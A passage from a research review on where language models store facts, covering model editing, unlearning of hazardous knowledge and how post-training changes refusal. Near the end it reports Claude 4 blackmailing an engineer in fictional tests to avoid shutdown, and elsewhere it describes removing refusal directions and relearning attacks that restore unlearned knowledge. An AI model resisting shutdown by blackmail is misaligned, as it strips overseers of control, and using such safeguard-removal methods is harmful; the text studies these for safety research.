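The tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, its correlation with the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation would have been positive if edits worked best where tracing places the fact. The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in rewrite scores that a statistical model accounts for. R² was 0.947 using only the choice of edited layer, 0.016 using only the tracing effect, and 0.948 using both.

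These figures make the result look cleaner than it is, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 0.947 probably reflects the difference between layer 28 and the others. But the high scores can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, used another dataset, and switched to GPT-2 XL, and also when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

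Inserting a falsehood may be the wrong task, since an edit can do that without changing the original fact. The researchers therefore tried four variants of the task. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the right answer is "Spain", and the original task was to make the model answer "Sweden".

| Version of the task | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
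| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" as unlikely as possible |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Produce "Spain" even when noise hides the subject |

They tried each version with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more room than before for the tracing effect to improve the prediction, but adding it never explained more than a further 3.2%. Of the four versions, Fact Erasure is the closest to what a developer would want for a dangerous fact, and tracing was no real help in choosing the layer for it.

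Tracing contributed most in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it explained about 3% more, roughly twice as much as elsewhere. Fact Forcing uses the same noised input as tracing, so the small improvement suggests that part of the mismatch comes from the noise. Tracing measures what helps a model recover from a corrupted input, and an ordinary edit has no corruption to repair. Even in Fact Forcing, a developer would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

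### Why the two disagree

The two studies conflict partly because Meng and colleagues compared averages. The average trace roughly agrees with the average success of edits, but averages can agree even when the two don't match for any single fact. Suppose half of a set of facts trace to layer 5 and half to layer 17, while all of them are easiest to edit at layer 11. The average traced layer is also 11, but none of the facts trace to that layer.

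Even on average, the layers identified by tracing don't exactly match those where edits work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that MEMIT-style edits to two diffusion models succeeded over a broad range of layers. The range where they worked best overlapped the traced range but didn't match it exactly, so the researchers chose each model's layers by trying edits directly.

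Averages can explain why tracing once seemed to guide editing, but not why an edit works at a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model retrieves at others. They did not test this, and they noted a reason to doubt it. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where information enters should matter.

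The way ROME works supports the idea. The search for v\* rewards any vector that produces the new answer, including one that is just strong enough to override the old answer. The edit also changes only one matrix, so anything other layers store about the subject remains in their weights.

GPT-2 XL's answer about Elon Musk's birthplace normally begins to surface only at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. Benz and colleagues saw this as a sign that the edit had overridden the stored birthplace. If the edit had simply replaced it, the new answer should have emerged at about the usual depth. Editing at layer 7, where the trace for this prompt pointed, gave similar results, so the early appearance wasn't caused by choosing the wrong layer.

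That result covers one fact in an old model, but a larger experiment found something similar. Friedman and Song compared the internal features of Gemma-2-2B before and after each of 500 MEMIT edits, keeping only features that changed more than they did on control prompts. Features that gained activity made up 14.0% of those active after the edit, and features that lost activity made up 3.2% of those active before it. The edits seem to add much more than they remove. Again, the transcoder fits less well after an edit, which may affect these figures, and neither study tested whether the old answer can still be recovered.

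A different explanation is that recalling a fact takes several steps, and an edit can succeed at any step that recall depends on. This fits the multi-layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found. It can also explain successful edits in early layers, where processing may still be identifying which subject the name refers to.

It is less convincing that edits to late layers replace a necessary step in processing the subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that a subject needs only about five layers of processing on average, yet ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. If GPT-J is at all similar, an edit that late more likely supplies an answer that the remaining attention layers can still pick up, which is a form of override.

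The two accounts may describe different edits. A high rewrite score means only that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Edits that also hold for reworded prompts are most common in the middle layers. These edits may change a step that many prompts share, while an edit near the output may do little more than link the new answer to one prompt.

Tracing does seem to help in choosing which token to edit. ROME works best at the subject's last token, which tracing had identified. In the two diffusion models, edits were also most effective there. They were still strong at the subject's first token but much weaker at positions after the subject. Hase and colleagues accept this as a contribution of tracing, but point out that it too rests on averages.

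### What an edit disturbs and what it leaves behind

Editing one fact can change a model's answers about others, which researchers call a ripple effect. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes before making the edit. Their method, CLaRE, calculates the cosine similarity between two facts' activations, taken at the last token of each subject in the deepest layer identified as important by tracing. A high similarity should mean that editing one fact will disturb the other.

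They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects and sampled 1,000 pairs for each of three models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They edited one fact in each pair with five methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and measured how far the model's output for the other fact shifted. The rank correlation between similarity and this shift ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. An older method that compares gradients reached correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 and took nearly three times as long.

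The facts didn't have to be related in meaning. In the paper's illustration, editing a political fact changes the model's answer to a question about music. We would expect this from ROME's algebra, because the shift in another fact's value depends on how its key aligns with k\*, and two keys can be similar for reasons unrelated to their subjects.

The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on facts picked at random, because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation. A shift in the output also doesn't always change the answer. Still, even if tracing is a poor way to decide where to make an edit, activations from a traced layer may help a developer see which facts the edit puts at risk.

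Besides causing the unwanted changes that CLaRE measures, edits can fail to make changes they should. Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits may not carry over to synonyms or reversed statements. Changing the reverse of a fact takes a second edit, and MEMIT has the same limitation.

A person who learned that the Space Needle was in Paris would also conclude that it was in France and that visitors could pay in euros. ROME does not work out such consequences. Its objective includes only the edited prompt and a penalty for changing what kind of thing the subject is. Meng and colleagues say that even after a successful edit, the model will fill in plausible new details that have no basis in evidence.

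### When edits accumulate

A single edit can occasionally cause severe damage to a model. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. The denominator in ROME's formula then falls far outside its normal range, and the change to W is roughly a thousand times larger than usual. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem.

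Damage from accumulated edits is harder to prevent. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the original results at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table gives the share of CounterFact edits for which the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | No edits | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
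| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The test compares two answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. All four models were near that level at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may have run out of free directions. GPT-J's return to 97.8% after another 5,000 edits is hard to reconcile with this, because more edits should not create more free directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. GPT-J's scores on general language tasks also declined only gradually, without the collapse seen on CounterFact, so 5,000 is not a reliable figure for AlphaEdit's limit.

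The loss of general ability in Llama 3 8B is more consistent. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The edits also affected a disposition. Llama's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, although none of the edits concerned refusal.

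AlphaEdit also transfers unevenly to other models. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success after 2,000 edits, but reached only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B and 48.9% on Phi-3. The Phi-3 result may reflect the set-up more than the editing, since the unedited model already rated right and wrong answers as about equally likely. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks an assumption behind the formula. Friedman and Song still managed to edit the model, using MEMIT to change where it places the Eiffel Tower.

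Standard scores can hide serious damage. In the MEMIT comparison, fine-tuning had the highest success rate at 10,000 edits, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text. Suresh and Hariharan's AlphaEdit models also produced incoherent text, even where their success rates matched the original paper's. A fault in the generation code explained some of it. Fixing it helped the unedited models, but the edited ones still wrote incoherently, and the cause is unknown.

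CounterFact is also an easy test because its answers are short. With Llama 3's tokenizer, 98% of them are a single token long, compared with only 16% in KAMEL, a collection of facts that *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses to test longer answers. Edits succeed less often as answers get longer, and the drop is much steeper in diffusion models than in left-to-right ones. Diffusion models fill in an answer piece by piece, but the original edits were computed only with the answer completely blank. Including partly filled answers in the computation restored much of the lost performance.

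### Editing a dangerous fact

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop naming the precursor of some toxic compound. If the question has a short, known answer, an edit can make the model name a harmless substance instead, usually even when the question is reworded. A few such edits should do little damage to the rest of the model. Tracing would suggest editing at the last token of the compound's name, but the developer would have to try several layers to find the best one.

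The edit might not stop the model from answering the reverse question, about what the precursor can be used to make. The model might also still answer correctly in a multiple-choice format, since Elhelo and colleagues found that models use partly different components for different question formats. If the edit works by overriding the original link, that link is still in the weights of other layers.

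Dangerous knowledge is rarely a single link between a subject and an object. Making a toxic compound requires knowing quantities and conditions and being able to work out what went wrong, and Meng and colleagues say that MEMIT doesn't cover procedural knowledge. To edit a procedure as hundreds of separate facts, a developer would need a complete list of them, covering every direction and format in which a user might ask. Each edit would also introduce a falsehood that the model might repeat to a chemist with a legitimate question.

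## Can dangerous knowledge be cut out after training?

Unlearning starts from documents instead of a list of facts. The developer gathers documents on the dangerous subject (the forget set) and documents that stand for everything worth keeping (the retain set). Further training then makes the model worse at the first and, ideally, no worse at the second. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, write the goal as minimizing

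−L_f + λL_r,

where L_f is the model's prediction error on the forget set, L_r is its error on the retain set, and λ sets how much the retain set counts.

Someone still has to decide which knowledge counts as dangerous. Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge that a person would need to culture a dangerous pathogen. Facts about a subject are also connected, so a model that has lost one may be able to infer it from the rest. *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "superficial unlearning" for methods that leave such connected knowledge in place or erase unrelated knowledge.

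*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called unlearning. One is to undo the influence of particular training examples, such as one person's phone number. The other is to remove a whole concept or capability, regardless of which examples the model learned it from. Removing dangerous knowledge requires the second, but many of the most careful experiments on where knowledge is stored test the first, because researchers can control invented personal details much more easily than what a model knows about biology.

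The surest way to remove dangerous knowledge would be to delete the documents that contain it, called the forget set, and retrain the model from scratch, but this costs far too much for a large model. Retraining still provides a standard for unlearning. Ideally, an unlearned model would behave like one that had never seen the forget set.

### WMDP and RMU

Most work on hazardous knowledge uses a benchmark and a method that Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. The benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It is a proxy because it tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, not whether they could build one with the model's help. A model that guesses among the four options scores 25%, so successful unlearning should reduce the score to about that level without lowering scores on other tests.

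The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. The experimenter picks a layer and a random vector u, which stays fixed. If h(t) is the activation at token t in that layer and h₀(t) is what it was before unlearning, RMU minimizes

‖h(t) − cu‖² on the forget set and ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on the retain set,

where c sets the length of the target vector. Hazardous text thus produces much the same meaningless activation whatever it says, while other text should produce the activations it always did. According to Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, RMU changes only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

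RMU therefore intervenes at a particular place without locating the knowledge. If some hazardous facts are stored in the weights of later layers, RMU leaves them there and feeds those layers noise. A small change that stopped the noise might make the facts usable again.

The noise also affects legitimate science. Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B and compared its effects on the WMDP forget set, other text from the same fields, and Wikipedia. They measured how strongly the prediction error on each kind of text responds to small changes in each weight, then calculated how far the whole pattern had shifted after unlearning. It shifted by 7.05% for the forget set, 6.04% for the neighbouring text and 0.24% for Wikipedia. The uncertainty on the 6.04% figure is 1.19 points, so the first two may not differ. The model's perplexity rose about a hundredfold on the neighbouring text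 but did not change on Wikipedia, so a developer who checked only Wikipedia would have missed the damage.

### Relearning as a test

A low WMDP score can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that it is still in the weights but the model can't retrieve it. Researchers tell these apart by training the unlearned model a little further and measuring how much of the knowledge comes back. The test is also realistic for open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

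A model trained on the test questions will learn the answers even if it never knew them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore follows an earlier design and divides the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. It applies unlearning to both parts, retrains the model on 80% of the questions and tests it on the other 20%. After RMU, accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions was 28.7%, close to guessing, and retraining raised it to 54.6%. On biology, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 49.8%. The retraining data contained few clues to the held-out answers, so most of this knowledge must have survived in the weights.

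Retraining on one subject can sometimes restore unlearned knowledge of another. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies RMU-type methods, reports that a few samples from the forget set, or from related harmless text, fully restored the lost knowledge. It also reports that samples from one WMDP domain (biology or cybersecurity) restored knowledge in the other, while Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back. Cybersecurity text can't teach a model virology, so unlearning may have disrupted a step that the model uses for both subjects, and retraining may have repaired it.

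Newer methods resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also tests a combination of RMU with two other techniques. It held biology accuracy to 39.5% after retraining, although it had removed less knowledge in the first place, leaving accuracy at 32.2% before retraining. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage after RMU and finds less recovery, both after retraining on hazardous examples and after retraining on ordinary instruction data that contain none of the forgotten material. Retraining on more of the hazardous examples still restored more of the knowledge.

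A model that never knew a subject can learn it, so unlearning can't be expected to prevent relearning entirely. For comparison, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) runs the same relearning on a model trained only on the retained data. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, that model could still reproduce little of the removed material. The RMU model's ability to reproduce it rebounded sharply with the usual way of updating weights and less so with the paper's own method. An unlearned model that relearns the material much faster than one that never knew it has probably kept some of it.

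### Hiding the knowledge in known weights

If relearning works because unlearning leaves the stored knowledge alone, a method that changed the weights storing that knowledge should resist relearning better. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found that existing methods hardly altered the MLP vectors that seemed to encode a concept. But their test depends on having identified the right vectors, and nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores its knowledge to check them against.

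In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such a record by choosing the weights before the model saw the data. They divided 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, picked individually from across the network. When the model trained on text about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set.

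The researchers did this in two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. They left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers, and later trained the last two to answer questions about the profiles. Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for either model to memorize the details reliably. Even at 5%, the models learned fewer details than when all the weights could change.

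They then tried to remove the forget set with three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, with less pressure on answers that are already improbable. MemFlex finds the parts of the network where the gradients for the forget and retain sets point in different directions, and changes only those parts. AlphaEdit, the editing method, confines its changes to directions that other facts barely depend on. For comparison, they also tested OracleGrad, which was given the true list of weights and could change only those. It trained them to raise the error on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

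Boglioni and colleagues scored precision as the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's mask had changed more than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Suppose two weights inside the mask changed by 5 and 1, and two outside changed by 3 and 0. The inside weight changed more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so the score is 0.75. A method that ignores the mask scores about 0.5. They also tried other measures of change, such as whether a weight's change reversed what the model had learned, and used each method's best score.

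The table shows the results for email addresses. The second and third columns give the share of tokens that the model still got right in each address it was meant to forget.

| Method | Still right, 1B | Still right, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 points | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 points | 0.500 | 0.500 |
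| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 points | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 points | 0.915 | 0.911 |

The ordinary methods changed the right weights barely more often than chance would. Judged by its answers, the larger model forgot the addresses as completely with MemFlex as with OracleGrad, even though MemFlex had no measurable precision in choosing which weights to change. OracleGrad's high score follows from its design. The score is presumably below 1 because some of the weights OracleGrad was free to change did not change.

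To test relearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model to answer questions about people whose details it had memorized but who belonged to neither set. This training can restore the habit of answering without teaching the model the forgotten details. They then asked about each of the 100 forgotten profiles up to 200 times and counted how many profiles leaked a correct detail. Large parts of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after OracleGrad.

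That order did not hold for every kind of detail. SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, despite its near-chance precision. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, but that model leaked much less in general, and the researchers can't say whether it had forgotten more thoroughly or the attack was too simple for it. So a method can resist relearning without changing the right weights. However, SimNPO also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, and a model damaged that badly may leak less because it does everything worse.

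OracleGrad is given the location, but it also uses a different training rule from the other methods. Running the same rule on an equally large set of random weights would isolate the value of the location, but the paper reports no such run. The scattered masks also put the existing methods at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers and cannot pick out one weight in twenty.

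A more basic objection is that the researchers put the knowledge where they later looked for it. Their result suggests how useful a known location could be, but it gives no reason to think that knowledge acquired in ordinary training has one. Boglioni and colleagues accept that storage in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. Invented phone numbers are also very different from laboratory skill, because each is a separate string that nothing else in the model depends on.

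### A known location against a random one

An earlier experiment, in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), had the control that LACUNA lacks. In their survey, Li and colleagues had rated methods that locate knowledge before removing it as high on both robust forgetting and preserving other abilities. Lee, Hwang and colleagues doubted that the location was responsible for these strengths.

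Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B unlearn a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. With each of three existing localization methods, they selected the 10% of MLP value vectors that seemed most relevant, then ran the same unlearning procedure on each selection and on a random 10%. They tracked forgetting and retention throughout training and summarized the trade-off as a single score, where higher is better. The random selection scored higher than all three methods in both models, with 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo.

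The localization methods may have identified the wrong vectors, so the researchers ran a test in which they knew where the information was stored. They trained a model on the retain set, then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set. Next, they unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing the vectors that held it and once by changing an equally large random set that did not. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of success, no difference was statistically significant. With one widely used method in Llama, unlearning scored 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 at the random one.

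Ordinary unlearning objectives reward only changes in the final answer, which may make them too indirect to exploit a known location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each layer's MLP output to match that of the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that a well-trained intervention on truthfulness often worked just as well at random attention heads.

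The experiment shows convincingly that a developer can change a model's answers without touching the weights that supply them. It doesn't show that changing the wrong vectors removes the knowledge as well as changing the right ones, because Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but not relearning. Changes to the wrong vectors might only cancel the effect of the right ones, and a little training could undo that. LACUNA tested relearning but lacked this study's random control, so neither study settles whether knowing where knowledge is stored makes forgetting last.

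### Evidence for choosing the right components

Two other projects, both working with knowledge that models acquired in ordinary training, report that choosing the right components helps. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attempts targeted the wrong ones. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the answer, which favours those that carry a fact to the output. If an edit damages only those components, the fact remains inside the model and may still reach the output through others. Guo and colleagues therefore targeted the MLPs that look the fact up.

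Their main test used athletes and the sports they play, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They trained a probe at each layer to read an athlete's sport, and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest. For a second set of varied facts, which a simple probe can't cover, they found the components that write the answer directly, then looked for MLPs that act mainly through those components. In both cases they fine-tuned only the chosen parts so that the model would give new, false answers, and compared the results with those from equally large selections made by other methods.

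The edits to lookup MLPs carried over to multiple-choice questions much better, by more than 40 percentage points in the test with selected athletes. To test relearning, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. The models edited at the lookup stage recovered about 20% of the old answers, while those edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered up to 63%. After the tracing-based edits, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers.

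This is better evidence of removal than a low score on the original question, but the relearning result comes from a single task. In the other tasks, the old answers returned too easily or not at all, regardless of which components the researchers had changed. The edited models had also learned a wrong sport for each athlete, so the low recovery may partly reflect how firmly they had learned it.

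The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their true and random locations were both scattered through the MLPs of the whole network, so they tested whether the choice of vectors matters, not whether the stage of recall does. Reaching the lookup stage could matter even if the choice of vectors within it doesn't.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, looked for where models store hazardous knowledge. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each WMDP question with a harmless one on the same topic. It swaps activations between the two and looks for components where the swap makes the model worse at the dangerous question, or better at picking the dangerous question's answer when given the harmless prompt. The search narrows from layers to attention or MLP blocks, then to single matrices, and finally to about 1% of the weights in those matrices.

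For each selected matrix, LOCUS finds the main directions that separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones and removes any part they share with directions used for general tasks. It then removes the remaining directions from the matrix's input, much as ablation removes a direction from an activation. Finally, 100 training steps raise the error on dangerous questions, with each step adjusted to avoid directions that would affect general performance.

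LOCUS cut Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general tests. Ordinary gradient ascent, which raises the error on the forget set by changing the whole network, cut accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Results were similar in two smaller models, where LOCUS kept 95.1% and 95.5%. The 87.4% figure for gradient ascent doesn't match the separate test scores, which give about 79% by the paper's own formula. The lower figure would make the advantage of LOCUS larger.

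Qwen's score of 38.9% is still well above the 25% that guessing would give. It had beaten chance by 37.1 points and lost 23.2 of them, so it kept more than a third of its lead. The general tests also don't measure how well the model does on legitimate biology or chemistry close to the target, where RMU caused so much damage. Reassuringly, unlearning biology lowered Qwen's scores on cybersecurity and chemistry by less than a point each, so LOCUS had not just taught the model to fail at questions written in the WMDP style.

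Location does seem to affect these results. Das and Roy usually got much less forgetting when they intervened on randomly chosen modules than when they intervened on the same number of selected ones. The gap narrowed as they allowed more modules, which may explain why Lee and colleagues saw no difference when they changed 10% of the value vectors. The choice of weights matters most when a developer can change very few, because changing many gives several ways to reach the same output. The knowledge was also spread beyond a small group of modules. The most important fifth of Qwen's modules accounted for about 58% of the measured effect, and the rest of the effect was spread across the rest of the network.

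In their harshest relearning test, Das and Roy trained an adapter on 100 dangerous biology questions they had set aside. Qwen had scored 64.8% on biology before any unlearning.

| Method | Before retraining | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Method that alters representations | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

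After 100 steps, almost all of the knowledge removed by gradient ascent had returned, as had about three quarters of the knowledge removed by LOCUS. Das and Roy describe this as delayed recovery and don't claim to have deleted the knowledge. LOCUS also differs from the other methods in how it chooses directions and protects general abilities, so location alone can't explain the slower recovery. An ablation does suggest that location matters for selectivity, since removing the localization stage from LOCUS worsened the balance between forgetting and general performance more than removing any other stage.

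### When dangerous and useful knowledge overlap

Even a perfect map of where a model stores knowledge would be of limited use if the same weights and directions served both virology and vaccine research. Researchers call this entanglement and had long assumed that it makes unlearning more destructive. Das and Roy measured an overlap of 0.19 to 0.32 between the directions for dangerous questions and those for general tasks, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that the dangerous directions lie entirely within the general ones. But the overlap in a finished model is fixed, so measuring it can't show whether less overlap would help.

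Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. In each model, they reserved one attention head and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons per layer for biology. For part of the training, biology articles could update only the reserved weights, and the model had to process a sample of other articles with those weights switched off. This part ranged from 0% to 100% of training across the six models. The larger it was, the further apart the model's activations for biology and for other subjects were, with most of the change between 40% and 60%.

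They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, none of which used any information about the reserved weights. They measured how much the error on other subjects had risen once the error on biology had risen by a fixed amount. Under both RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the rise on other subjects was about a quarter as large in the least entangled models as in the most entangled one. Under the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their old values, the rise in the most entangled model was only 1.3 times that in the least entangled models, and the uncertainties overlapped.

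Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, are harder to preserve, and the unlearning methods did nothing to protect them. The less entangled models also did better on these subjects under two of the methods, but the result for RMU was unclear. This matters because the abilities most worth protecting when removing dangerous knowledge are usually those closely related to it.

The experiment holds the data and the unlearning methods constant, so it is good evidence that how a model is organized affects the damage from unlearning. It is weaker evidence about entanglement alone, because training that separates biology from other subjects also concentrates it in particular weights, which may also have helped unlearning. A developer working with natural knowledge in a finished model can't choose how separate or concentrated that knowledge is.

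## Can a tendency be edited the way a fact is?

Developers routinely change a model's tendencies during post-training. Pre-training produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through example conversations and rewards for good answers. Comparing a model before and after post-training can therefore show how changing its tendencies alters the network, and whether this affects the places where facts are recalled.

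### What post-training changes

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each base model with the developer's finished chat version and with a version that other groups had trained only to imitate example answers. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

To locate facts, the researchers used a form of causal tracing without noise. They gave the model pairs of statements to label as true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied one activation at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". Averaging these measurements over a dataset gives a map of the layers and tokens that matter. In the Llama family, the base model's map correlated at about 0.98 or more with the map of each post-trained version on all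 seven datasets.

The maps are coarse because the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps. Even so, a few values differed by half of the full range. Copying activations also tests which activations control the answer, not where the model stores the fact, so the result means that facts reach the answer by much the same route before and after post-training.

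Du and colleagues then copied activations from one model into another. Copying from the base model into the post-trained versions nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently adds new ways of representing a fact while the old ones remain usable.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over from the base model to the chat model. A probe trained on base Llama scored within four percentage points of the chat version's probe on all six test sets, and steering with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering with the chat model's.

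Refusal was different. The table gives the share of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that the chat version of Llama refused when the researchers removed or added refusal directions taken from different models.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat version itself | 1% | 100% |
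| The version trained by imitation | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers computed the directions. They compared harmful with harmless requests, but the base model refused only 21% of the harmful ones. Its "refusal" direction therefore mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and may be closer to the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal. If so, the base model already represents harm, and post-training makes refusal depend on that representation.

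Transfer in the other direction supports this. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that a refusal direction from a chat model also works in its base model, according to Du and colleagues. The later layers of a base model can evidently turn the right signal into a refusal before any safety training.

### Does the knowledge stay?

If post-training changes the refusal signal but barely changes how the model retrieves facts, the model can learn to refuse a question without forgetting the answer. The tendency to refuse governs whether the model uses the facts it has stored. Removing the refusal direction tests this more directly, because a model that had lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject could give little information about it once it stopped refusing. When Foo and Lee removed the direction in Qwen2.5-Omni, three quarters of the refusals turned into harmful answers.

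Preference training against toxic language seems to work similarly. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues, who found that the training left in place the MLP vectors that promote toxic words. The model had learned many small offsets that steered its activations around them.

The tracing results alone can't show that dangerous knowledge survives post-training. The statements tested were about topics such as cities, translations and the relative size of numbers, which no developer trains a model to refuse. Post-training could in principle affect knowledge of virology differently from knowledge of geography. But ordinary safety training gives a model that declines to answer no further reward for forgetting the answer.

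### How deep does safety training go?

In 2024, two groups argued that the safety training of open chat models was shallow. Wei and colleagues found that much of a model's safe behaviour depended on a small share of its parameters, which hardly affected its general usefulness. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affected the first few words of a reply. Whether a reply began by refusing or complying, it usually continued that way.

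Newer results suggest the depth varies with the model and its training. Removing Llama's own refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in Meta's chat version, but lowered them only from 99% to 79% in the version trained by imitation. The cause is unclear, because the two versions share a base model but differ in both training data and training method, and the researchers may have found a poor direction for one of them. The first words also matter less in a model such as GPT-OSS-20B, which can reverse its decision while it reasons in writing.

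Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it covers only some of the situations in which people use the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety data used to train Claude 4, a model developed by Anthropic, consisted of ordinary chats. In tests using fictional scenarios, where the model worked on its own with tools such as email, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

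Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was that safety training had taught the model too little in some situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. One of their remedies was to add descriptions of tools to the chat-based safety exercises, although the tools were no help with the requests. Scores on the fictional tests then improved somewhat faster during training.

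### Training on actions and training on reasons

The obvious repair is to train the model on more cases like the ones it fails. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, whereas most localization research uses small open models. They generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI refused to use it. They then measured how often the trained model misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

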